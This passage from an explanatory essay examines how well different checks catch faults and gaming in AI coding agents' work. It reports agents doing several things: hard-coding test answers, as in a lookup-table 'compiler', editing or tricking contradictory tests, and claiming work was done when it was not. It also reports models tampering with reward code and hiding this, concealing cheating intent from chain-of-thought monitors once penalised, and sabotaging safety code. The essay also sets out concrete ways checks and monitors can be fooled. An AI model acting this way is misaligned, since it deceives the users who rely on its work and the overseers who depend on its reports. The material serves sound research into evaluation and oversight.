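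Dependency distance counts what a test needs in order to build, whatever happens when the test runs. It is therefore different from measurement distance, and this result doesn't prove that distant checks are useless. The researchers' explanation is that a package uses only part of each package it depends on, and less and less of those further down. A test twenty dependencies away may therefore never execute the changed code. In the formula, that makes P(E) small, but it gives no information about errors that disappear before they reach the output.

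Most tests were also within ten dependencies to begin with, and Google's system skipped tests that were too large, probably including some of its most thorough ones. Memon and colleagues don't expect the number ten to hold at other companies. Their result does support choosing distant tests based on the code they exercise, since a test that runs a whole product may still miss the part that changed.

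### Tests that never run the real component

A nearby test can also fail to execute the fault if its author has replaced the faulty component with a stand-in, usually called a mock. Programmers use mocks because a real database or web service makes tests slow and unpredictable. Suppose the export's database query drops invoices dated the 31st. A unit test with a mock database never sends the query, so P(E) is zero, and neither 29 runs nor 299 will find the fault.

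Coding agents appear to use mocks more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 projects set up for use with coding agents. They counted a commit as an agent's if it named one as author or co-author, and found 48,563 such commits. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

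Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier for an agent to generate but less effective at checking how real components work together. Alternatively, people may give agents the kinds of work that call for mocks. The study counts how often mocks appear, not how many faults they hide, and some of the added mocks were surely sensible. It also counted agent commits that had no signature as human, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

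The researchers recommend writing rules about mocks into the instruction files that agents read. This should help when an agent uses mocks out of habit, but not when it has misunderstood the real database.

### Correct work that fails the check

Reading closer to the code catches errors before they can disappear, but it takes more work and also raises false alarms. Yu, Srisa-an and Rothermel (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Fault-Detection Capabilities of Internal Oracles*, measured both missed faults and false alarms in one experiment. They used five programs that do several things at once and a device driver, the software through which a computer controls a piece of hardware. They had an experienced programmer plant most of the faults, and each program got 1,000 tests.

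Oracles that checked only the output missed 25 of 60 real faults and raised no false alarms. Oracles that monitored events inside the program, such as two processes writing to the same memory without coordinating, missed 6 but raised 18 false alarms. In one case that the output oracle missed, two processes collided but wrote the same value, so the output was correct. Yu and colleagues found that, in general, oracles closer to the fault caught more faults but also raised more false alarms. Six of the 18 false alarms were still useful because they concerned code that could fail if used with different components.

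Tests for coding agents can go wrong in a similar way, by requiring details that the request never mentioned. Suppose a unit test for the export calls a function named monthly_total and expects a whole number of cents. If the agent's code gives the function a different name or returns euros, it fails the test even if the bookkeeper gets a perfect file. Checking the export in a browser session wouldn't reveal the difference.

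This has happened on a large scale in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that asks coding agents to add features to real software projects. Its tests must confirm that the new feature works and the old ones still do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task inside the project, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

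The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and required implementation details that the instructions didn't specify. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed, and others pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents and the researcher for 4.1%.

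OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since tasks the filter didn't flag got no closer review. OpenAI attributes the strict tests to how the benchmark's makers collected them. Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them as a fair standard for every solution.

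Frontier models reached 80.3% on the public tasks despite the broken ones. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and a capable agent can sometimes infer an unstated detail from the surrounding code. A model may also have seen the original solution in training, a kind of contamination OpenAI had found in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A test that accepts only the original programmer's choices favors a model that remembers them over one that solves the problem afresh, so tests that are strict about internal details can be easier to game as well as less fair.

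Checks at a distance can also reject correct work. A browser script that looks for a button labelled "Export" will reject a page where the button is labelled "Download". But if the script uses only what the request specifies and what a user can see, correct work can fail it in far fewer ways.

### Code written to pass

All these experiments concern faults that nobody designed to get past a check. Voas and Miller choose their mutations without regard to any check, and the programmers who introduced the bugs in Defects4J wanted their code to work. Many of coding agents' mistakes are accidental, so the results should apply to much of their work. The results apply less well to an agent that looks for ways to pass the check, or to one trained with the check as its reward.

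Training that rewards passing a check can favor the faults that the check tends to miss, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy faults, which each run of the check catches 10% of the time, and hard faults, which it catches 1% of the time. After 29 independent runs, about 5% of the easy faults and 75% of the hard ones remain undetected. If developers reward only the attempts that pass, 94% of the faults they reward will be hard ones. Detection rates measured on ordinary bugs will then overstate how well the check catches the agent's faults.

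An agent that knows the test inputs can do more damage, because it can write code that is correct only for those months, so the test never executes the fault. The 299 runs then provide no more evidence than one, because they all pass for the same reason. Drawing new months that the agent hasn't seen would make the runs informative again, at any measurement distance. *SpecBench* uses held-out tests to look for roughly this problem.

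The agent may also control where an error stops propagating. Errors usually disappear by luck, when later code happens to discard the difference, but an agent could write code that replaces a wrong total just before the check reads it. An internal check is particularly easy to defeat this way, because the program could compute a correct total for the assertion and write something else to the file. A check on the file would catch that, because it reads what the bookkeeper gets. The internal check's tenfold advantage in the discount example also came from being placed where the fault was, and an agent that can see the check can take its shortcut somewhere else.

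The link between hidden errors and lost information probably also applies to deliberate gaming. Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that accidental errors disappear more often when the output reveals less about the state behind it, and faking a result should also be easier for an agent when the check reads less. A program can pass a check of March's total by producing one correct number, but it needs 200 correct lines to pass a check of all 200 invoices in the file. How much a check reads doesn't depend on how far from the code it reads, so a unit test that compares every line may well be harder to fool than a browser script that only waits for the message "Export complete".

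## Code fitted to the tests

The crudest way to fit code to known tests is to store the answers, as in the export that returns 425 for the three test invoices. A less obvious way is to handle each feature the tests cover, but only on its own. Suppose one test of the export uses a discounted invoice and another uses an invoice in dollars. The agent writes a routine for discounts and a routine for currencies, and both tests pass. But a discounted invoice in dollars comes out wrong, because the discount routine treats every amount as euros.

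### Single features and combinations

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how much code of either sort agents produce. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program. The researchers' own solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a reader for the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. The agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. It can run these tests and revise its code many times. The researchers then run held-out tests, 93 on average, that check the same features in combination. On the database task, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may check all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the researchers' own solutions pass both sets of tests.

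The main measure is the reward hacking gap, Zhao and colleagues' term for the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. They ran three coding agents with various models about 2,000 times, and the visible scores were nearly always close to 100%, but the held-out scores were often far lower. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Newer models may do better, since the stronger models in the study had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

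The gap also grew with program size. The 90th percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21, so size leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. The visible tests also get sparser as programs grow, from about ten per thousand lines of code on small tasks to about one on large ones. Some of the growth in the gap may come from having fewer tests per line rather than from size itself.

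One task asked the agent Codex to write a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run kept the version with the higher visible score and discarded the real compiler.

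On the database task, one agent's program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each kind of command. The grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in from another table, so queries that used both failed. Zhao and colleagues inspected many programs by hand and found this kind of failure much more often than deliberate exploits such as the lookup table.

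### What the gap measures

The agent can't see SpecBench's held-out tests, and each one exercises more of the program than a visible test does. Either difference could cause a large gap between scores on the two sets. Neither is quite a difference in measurement distance, because both sets of database tests read the result of a query, although a combined query runs more of the agent's code.

The answer seems to differ between these two programs. The lookup table would fail on any test program that Codex hadn't seen, however simple, so hiding the tests exposed it. The database program would probably pass a hidden test of grouping alone. It fails on combinations, and would have failed visible tests of them too, at least until the agent saw the failures and repaired the code.

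Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, in one version about as difficult as the held-out ones, and left the held-out set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The researchers conclude that the agent could make the features work together but had lacked feedback on whether it had succeeded. On the compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, which they attribute to a larger set of tests placing conflicting demands on tightly connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. *AgentSWE* similarly found that giving the builders more visible cases shifted their scores but left the held-out results low.

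The database figure is uncertain because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores can also shrink because the visible score falls. If an agent's visible score drops from 100% to 74% while its held-out score stays at 65%, the gap narrows from 35 points to 9 without the program getting better. For the compiler, harder visible tests may have made cheating more attractive. They lower the score of a genuine but incomplete compiler, while a lookup table can store the answers to hard tests as easily as the answers to simple ones.

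So richer visible tests sometimes help a lot, and the experiment doesn't show how much hiding the tests contributes. To measure that, the researchers would need a second hidden set that tests one feature at a time, as the visible tests do. Failures on the new set would show how much the agent had fitted its code to particular inputs, and any further failures on the original hidden set, which combines features, would show how much harder combinations are.

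The gap can also result from inability. An agent that tries its best to build a database but can't make joining and grouping work together gets the same gap as one that never tried. Weaker models have larger gaps, and inability explains this at least as well as the idea that they cheat more.

The study also includes a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests. Nobody had tuned it to SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The tests used in its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, because the developers had optimised the compiler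 for an incomplete set of tests, but it seems more natural to call it an ordinary omission. Either way, a gap of about 15 points can arise without anybody fitting code to the visible tests, although the median gap for agents working alone on this task was 55 points.

An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, measured the same quality near the code and far from it. Agents tried to speed up small routines that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each routine ran alone, while the hidden measure was how fast a whole AI model trained with the routine built in. In 73.8% of cases, the routine ran faster alone but training didn't speed up. In a second set of tasks, on problems such as scheduling and packing, the hidden measure used more test cases of the same kind. There, the visible measure improved but the hidden one didn't in 46.8% of cases.

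We would expect that pattern if hiding the test and moving it further out both matter. But the tasks were very different, and the rule for graphics routines can fail to credit honest work. If a routine takes 1% of the training time, doubling its speed saves half a percent of that time, which can easily get lost in the noise.

### Hidden tests from the same pool

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, came closer to testing secrecy by itself. They put each of 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder with its test cases and the script that runs them, all of which the agent could read and edit. They had first removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. These held-out tests were therefore hidden but no more demanding than the visible ones.

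Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each attempted the problems. Fourteen of their solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. On inspection, seven of these were reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers, three used shortcuts that don't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Claude Code also wrote three shortcuts that passed both the visible and the hidden tests. A typical shortcut solves small cases properly and prints 0 for every large one, which is a good guess if the answer to most large test cases is 0. Hidden cases from the same pool have the same bias, so they don't expose the shortcut.

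Gabor and colleagues got better results from a model that read the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was legitimate. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cases of reward hacking. Adding the hidden tests helped little. However, the researchers reviewed by hand only the solutions that at least one method had flagged, plus a few others, so they could have overlooked cases that every method missed. They also confirmed only 12 cases of reward hacking. They still think hidden tests are useful as a first filter that takes little compute, because no hard-coded solution to the clear problems passed all of them.

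A judge that reads the code did well here, probably because contest solutions are short and a hard-coded answer is easy to spot. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), models checking for cheating caught 86–89% of it on contest problems but only 42–65% in real software projects, where a change can touch several files. In one case, the agent had made its code do the opposite of what the task required, to match a faulty test, and the model accepted the agent's explanation that this preserved "backward compatibility".

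Nine of the contest problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers. One problem has an enormous number of correct answers when the input is 1, but its test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1. Each agent hard-coded answers to between two and four of these nine problems, but to only about 2% or less of the clear ones. A test that is stricter than the instructions thus fails honest work and gives the agent a reason to look up the expected answer, since no other answer will pass.

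### What agents do with access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues wrote tests that contradict the specification. They had a model alter the tests of existing tasks, either by changing one expected value or by adding a second assertion that conflicts with the first. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. The researchers instructed agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong test. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two assertions conflicted. On contest problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%.

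Some agents edited the tests, but others found ways to pass them unchanged. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings at once. GPT-5 replaced the code with a special object that counts as equal to any string. This trick works only if the test reads the object in the program's memory. Measuring further from the code would have helped here. A test could have requested a page from the running application and read the error code as text, which could have matched only one of the two strings.

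In another task given to Claude Sonnet 3.7, the test required two different results from the same input. The agent wrote code that recognised the four settings used in the test, counted how often the test had called it, and returned a different answer the second time. A check that made the same two requests from outside wouldn't have helped, because it would have got the same two answers.

When the researchers made the tests read-only, agents that mostly cheated by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, cheated much less. Agents that wrote special cases could still do so. When the researchers hid the tests altogether, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

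The drop to nearly zero is weaker evidence for hiding tests than it seems. If a test wrongly expects 5 where the specification implies 4, an agent that can't see the test has no reason to return 5. With ordinary tests, a shortcut can pass hidden cases by luck, as Gabor and colleagues found. The loss of honest performance is probably the more general result, because agents use tests to find their mistakes.

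Besides access, instructions and the option to hand off a task affect how often models cheat. On contest problems with conflicting assertions, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. In the software projects, letting it hand an impossible task over to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. All these models date from 2025, so the rates themselves are probably out of date.

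In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied the effect of access on a check far from the code. They kept the check the same and varied mainly what agents could do with it. They gave agents a working table for web pages, with columns that users can sort and resize, and asked them to rebuild it in a different programming framework. The result had to be a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers can plug into their own pages. The check was 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. In 6 runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12 they could run the tests and see each test's name and whether it had passed, but they couldn't read the test code.

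Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. They had checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover clicking and dragging. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

A library shows nothing on the screen by itself, so the tests operate a demonstration page that should be using it. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed that the page did not use those parts by disabling them. With the library's resizing code disabled, all 29 resizing tests still passed in one such run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a run where the page did use the library. One agent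 reported that it had implemented the table and passed 222 tests, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and built no library.

The agents had built a table that worked, as the tests required, but not with the library the user had asked for. They hadn't memorised any answers, because they never saw the test code and the table did work. The browser tests were part of the problem too, because a table that uses the library looks the same in the browser as one that doesn't. A unit test that called the library directly would have failed if the library was missing. The check closer to the code would have been harder to pass without doing the work, which is evidence against a general rule that checks further from the code are more tamper resistant.

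The study covers one task, with two models and three runs of each model under each set of instructions, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the library in use in four of its six runs with access to the tests, while GPT-5.5 did so only in the run where it ignored them. Access also helped, since the tables worked almost perfectly when the agents could run the tests. A team that wants both working tables and use of the library could let the agent run the browser tests and then separately check that the page depends on the library, as the researchers did by switching off parts of the library.

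### Same logic, different names

Another approach leaves the check where it is and changes the inputs. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle lists some trains, their cars, and which trains go east. The model has to write a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given answers. A model can pass without finding any pattern if it just lists those answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

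The second checker renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other properties, and applies the model's original answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to trains by their old names. If an answer passes the first checker and fails the second, the researchers count it as a shortcut.

Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 such answers and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano gave 368. GPT-5 Mini gave none when set to reason briefly, 32 at the medium setting and 83 at the highest. Most of these shortcuts were on hard puzzles. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name. GPT-4o and other models trained, or presumably trained, without rewards from automatic checkers gave no such answers.

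Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, identically except for the checker that supplied the reward. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, scores on the two checkers rose together for about 250 steps and then diverged. By step 500, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the ordinary checker than on the renaming one, on a 10-point scale. The copy trained with the renaming checker scored almost the same on both throughout.

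This is the only study in this section that trained a model against each of two checks, and it has the cleanest comparison. Both checkers read the same answer at the same point, so measurement distance can't explain the result. The model could still have found a shortcut that survives renaming, which the study's measure wouldn't have detected. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and it didn't involve writing software.

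The puzzle experiment also bears on a wider disagreement about what training does when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training is robust to such errors, and any gaming was already present in the model before training. In the other, training amplifies gaming. The experiment supports the second account, at least for errors that a model can exploit every time. A list of answers always passes the ordinary checker, so training can reinforce it steadily, which wouldn't happen if the checker made mistakes at random.

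The same idea would work for the invoice export. A grader could change the customers' names and the invoice numbers, which should not change the total. That would catch code that recognises the test invoices by their numbers, but not code that always returns 425. Doubling every amount would catch both, because the total must then double. The grader can check this without the correct total. Generating new inputs at grading time is a stronger check.

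### Programs that recognise a test

New inputs don't help if a program can detect a test by other means. The best-known example comes from cars. Before a car goes on sale in the United States, it has to pass an emissions test on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for about 31 minutes while instruments measure the exhaust. Regulators publish the pattern so that anyone can repeat the test fairly.

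The exhaust is about as far from the engine's software as a check can get. The software controls the fuel and the exhaust treatment, the engine burns the fuel, and the exhaust passes through the treatment system before the instruments read it. The instruments also measure the pollution itself, which is what regulators care about. Volkswagen still defeated the test with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software.

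In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software recognised a test. If the engine started with temperatures and air pressure in a normal range, the software treated the drive as a test. It then tracked the distance the car covered over time, and kept emissions low as long as this stayed close to one of several stored patterns, each based on one or more official tests. Once the car had strayed from all of them, the software switched to normal driving. Later versions also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

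If the software mistook a drive to the shops for a test, the car would just run cleanly for a while, which wouldn't expose the cheat. The detection therefore didn't have to be precise. One of the later patterns was loose enough to match ten different official tests, and the software relied on the steering wheel to rule out ordinary driving. A regulator who quietly switched from one of those tests to another would still have seen the car run cleanly. An agent's code could recognise the name of a test database or the address of a grading server in the same way, and testing it with fresh invoices wouldn't expose the cheat.

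Measurements on the road exposed the cars' high emissions. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and up and down a mountain. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both had been under the limit when tested on rollers. The report doesn't name the makers, but a statement from the researchers' university, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

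The road tests worked because the car was in normal use, so the software didn't reduce emissions as it did on the rollers. Both kinds of test measured the exhaust, so the road tests took their measurements no further from the software. Measuring at that distance did help on the rollers, because the car had to actually produce clean exhaust to pass, but only for as long as the test lasted.

The road results didn't prove that anyone had cheated. The third car mostly met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain route. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalising from three cars, and road tests are hard to repeat exactly because traffic, weather and drivers vary. The ICCT, the research group that had commissioned the study, passed the results to regulators, whose own investigations led to the formal accusation in September 2015.

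Contag and colleagues later found the mechanism by examining the software itself, the closest point of measurement. They used technical documents that circulate among people who modify their cars, and wrote a program that searches engine software for the stored test patterns. It flagged 406 of 926 versions. The program worked because the researchers already knew what to look for, and the road measurements had given people a reason to look.

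## Tampering with the measurement

Volkswagen's software did not tamper with the measuring instruments, which measured the exhaust correctly. Another way to pass a test is to tamper with the instruments, or with whatever turns their readings into a verdict. A carmaker would have had to break into a laboratory to do that, but a coding agent may only have to edit a file, because its work and the check on that work are often on the same computer.

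### The grader and its inputs

When a script checks the invoice export through the browser, cause and effect should run like this:

action → code → behaviour → reading → verdict

Here the reading is the content of the downloaded file, and in training the verdict is also the reward. The agent may often be able to take a shortcut by changing either the reading or the verdict directly.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed such shortcuts with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, and most arrows show what directly affects what. An agent has an incentive to bring something about if it can, and if doing so raises the reward it receives. This is possible only if the diagram has an unbroken path of arrows from a decision,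 through the thing in question, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For example, an agent that can change its grader has no reason to if the grader already gives everything full marks.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its inputs. Changing the expected total in a unit test tampers with the reward function, while planting a file in the download folder tampers with its inputs. Writing code that stores the answers to known tests is neither, because the grader works as designed and receives accurate information about what the code does.

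They illustrate both with a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles control how much rocks and diamonds are worth. The best strategy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to step on the tiles until rocks and diamonds are each worth a point, then collect everything. In another version, the values are fixed, but the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by covering its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

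Whether these moves count as tampering depends on what the designer meant the agent to leave alone, not on anything in the grid itself. The same is true of software. Users often want an agent to correct a faulty test, so editing a test is tampering only if the agent wasn't supposed to change it, which makes tampering hard to count.

The analysis also gives a reason to worry about distant checks. When an agent and its grader rely on the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to navigate. Everitt and colleagues note that this incentive disappears if the grader has its own source of information. A coding agent works from the project's files and its own test runs, so it probably doesn't need the downloaded file that a browser script reads and would lose nothing by faking that file.

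### What an added link does

An agent that wants only a passing verdict can take the easiest route to it. Let F be the least effort needed to fool a check through the code alone, for instance by handling the test invoices as special cases. Let t₁ to tₙ be the effort needed to interfere with each later link in the chain, including the grader. Then:

tamper resistance = min(F, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Moving a check further from the code usually raises F, because there is more to fake. It also adds another t to the list, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in minutes of an agent's effort.

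| Check on the export | Fool it through the code | Tamper with the weakest link | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test with three known invoices, on a separate server | 5 | 600 | 5 |
| Unit test with fresh invoices, on a separate server | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| Browser session with a download folder the agent can write to | 240 | 10 | 10 |
| Browser session entirely on separate machines | 240 | 600 | 240 |

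If building the export honestly takes 90 minutes, only the last check makes honest work the easiest way to pass. Replacing the second check with the third would make tampering easier, even though the third measures something much further from the code. A distant measurement resists tampering only if the agent can't easily influence any of the links between its code and the measurement.

Longer chains are also harder to secure completely. If each link has an independent 5% chance of containing an unnoticed opening, a chain of five links has a 23% chance of containing at least one.

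Effort is a simplification, because a model in training doesn't compare how much effort its options take. It tries things, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. An easy way to tamper does no harm as long as the model hasn't tried it. But models presumably find easy ways to tamper more often than hard ones, so the least effort needed to tamper is still a reasonable guide to where tampering will start.

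### Several sensors

A team can also take several readings instead of one distant one. It might accept the export only if the downloaded file, the application's records and the accounts all show the same total. Suppose an agent that hasn't done the work tries to falsify all three, and each attempt succeeds one time in ten.

If the attempts succeed or fail independently, all three succeed 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. In another 27% of cases, one or two succeed, and the readings then disagree, which warns the team that something is wrong. Suppose instead that a test server produces all three readings from one database, and that the agent has a one in ten chance of getting write access to that database. With write access, the agent can falsify all three readings with a single change. It then succeeds 10% of the time and the readings never disagree, so three sensors protect the team no better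 than one.

Most real arrangements are somewhere in between. If there is a 2% chance that one action controls every sensor, and the sensors are otherwise independent, the agent succeeds about 2.1% of the time. Adding seven more sensors would lower this to 2.0%. Beyond the first few sensors, looking for what they have in common is much more useful than adding more.

The disagreements can reveal tampering. Roger and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built four datasets to test this. Each example describes some events and gives several yes-or-no measurements of whether a good outcome occurred. In the simplest dataset, the events are short computer programs in which a robber and a protector change the contents of a vault. The outcome is whether a diamond is still in the vault, and three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny enough, something hard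 enough, and something labelled a diamond. A hard rock left in the diamond's place would pass only the hardness check.

The researchers divided the examples into a trusted set and an untrusted set. In the trusted set, people understand the events well enough to rule out tampering, so all the measurements are correct. In the untrusted set, people can't rule it out, and the detector has no labels showing which measurements are correct. For coding agents, the trusted set might be small changes that a programmer has read line by line, and the untrusted set might be everything else.

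The vault data contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone, so anyone relying on the measurements would be wrong in a fifth of the all-positive cases. A further 15% have mixed readings, and in the rest all three are negative.

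The most successful method starts with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, including the false ones. To predict a false reading, the model may have to represent internally that the reading is false. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal state, to distinguish trusted examples, which contain no tampering, from examples with mixed readings, which do. They then tested whether the probe could also detect tampering that had falsified every sensor's reading.

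Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The probe did better than the other methods on most of the datasets, but worse than very simple baselines on one. On most datasets it also fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers, which no real team would have. The models were small by present standards, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a stronger model might represent tampering more clearly.

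The probe is trained on failed tampering, which leaves the sensors with mixed readings. If one action controls all the sensors, there are no mixed readings to train it on, and neither the sensors nor the probe can reveal the tampering. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data themselves, whereas a model that learned to tamper during training could do it in ways that look quite different internally.

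### Language models that learned to tamper

The best-known experiments on tampering by language models date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used. The experiments are still worth knowing because they followed models through training, which tests of finished models can't do.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild gaming leads to tampering. They trained an early Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Then they gave it a task it hadn't been trained on, in which it could edit a mock copy of the code that computed its reward. In 32,768 attempts it changed its reward 45 times, or 0.14%, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests to hide this. A comparison model not trained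 on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop flattering and altering checklists reduced the tampering but didn't end it.

The researchers designed the tasks to encourage gaming, and the rate was low, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often ordinary training would produce a model that tampers. The jump from flattery to rewriting the grader is still surprising.

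By 2025, models were tampering without such a curriculum. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies. Instructions didn't help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results from a METR test in which 80% of attempts involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the figure at 80%, and asking for methods that the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95%.

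Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (March 2025) watched tampering develop in a model being trained to solve programming tasks. The model found two ways to prevent the tests from running properly, each of which worked on many tasks. It often wrote its plans in its chain of thought, the notes that a reasoning model makes before it answers. Rogero quotes one plan to "circumvent verify to always return true". A second, weaker model caught 95% of the attempts to use the two exploits when it read both these notes and the agent's actions, compared with 60% when it read only the actions.

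The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to, so the monitor no longer caught it. The notes were another reading in the causal chain, and once the reward depended on them, the model had a reason to change what it wrote in them. The study covers one developer's models and a few exploits, and a monitor can only use notes that a model writes.

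*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to tamper. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat on these tasks and also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for a safety project meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

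Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, cutting the other misbehaviour by 75–90%. The model still cheated on nearly every task, so this doesn't help a team that wants a working invoice export. The rates don't carry over to ordinary training, because the researchers had told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating was possible.

More recent work suggests that training can lead a model to favour the grader over the user. Rogero describes a 2026 study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that taught versions of OpenAI's o3 different facts about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. When instructions and the grader conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. Such a model would have reason to look for weaknesses anywhere in the measurement chain.

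### Changing the incentive

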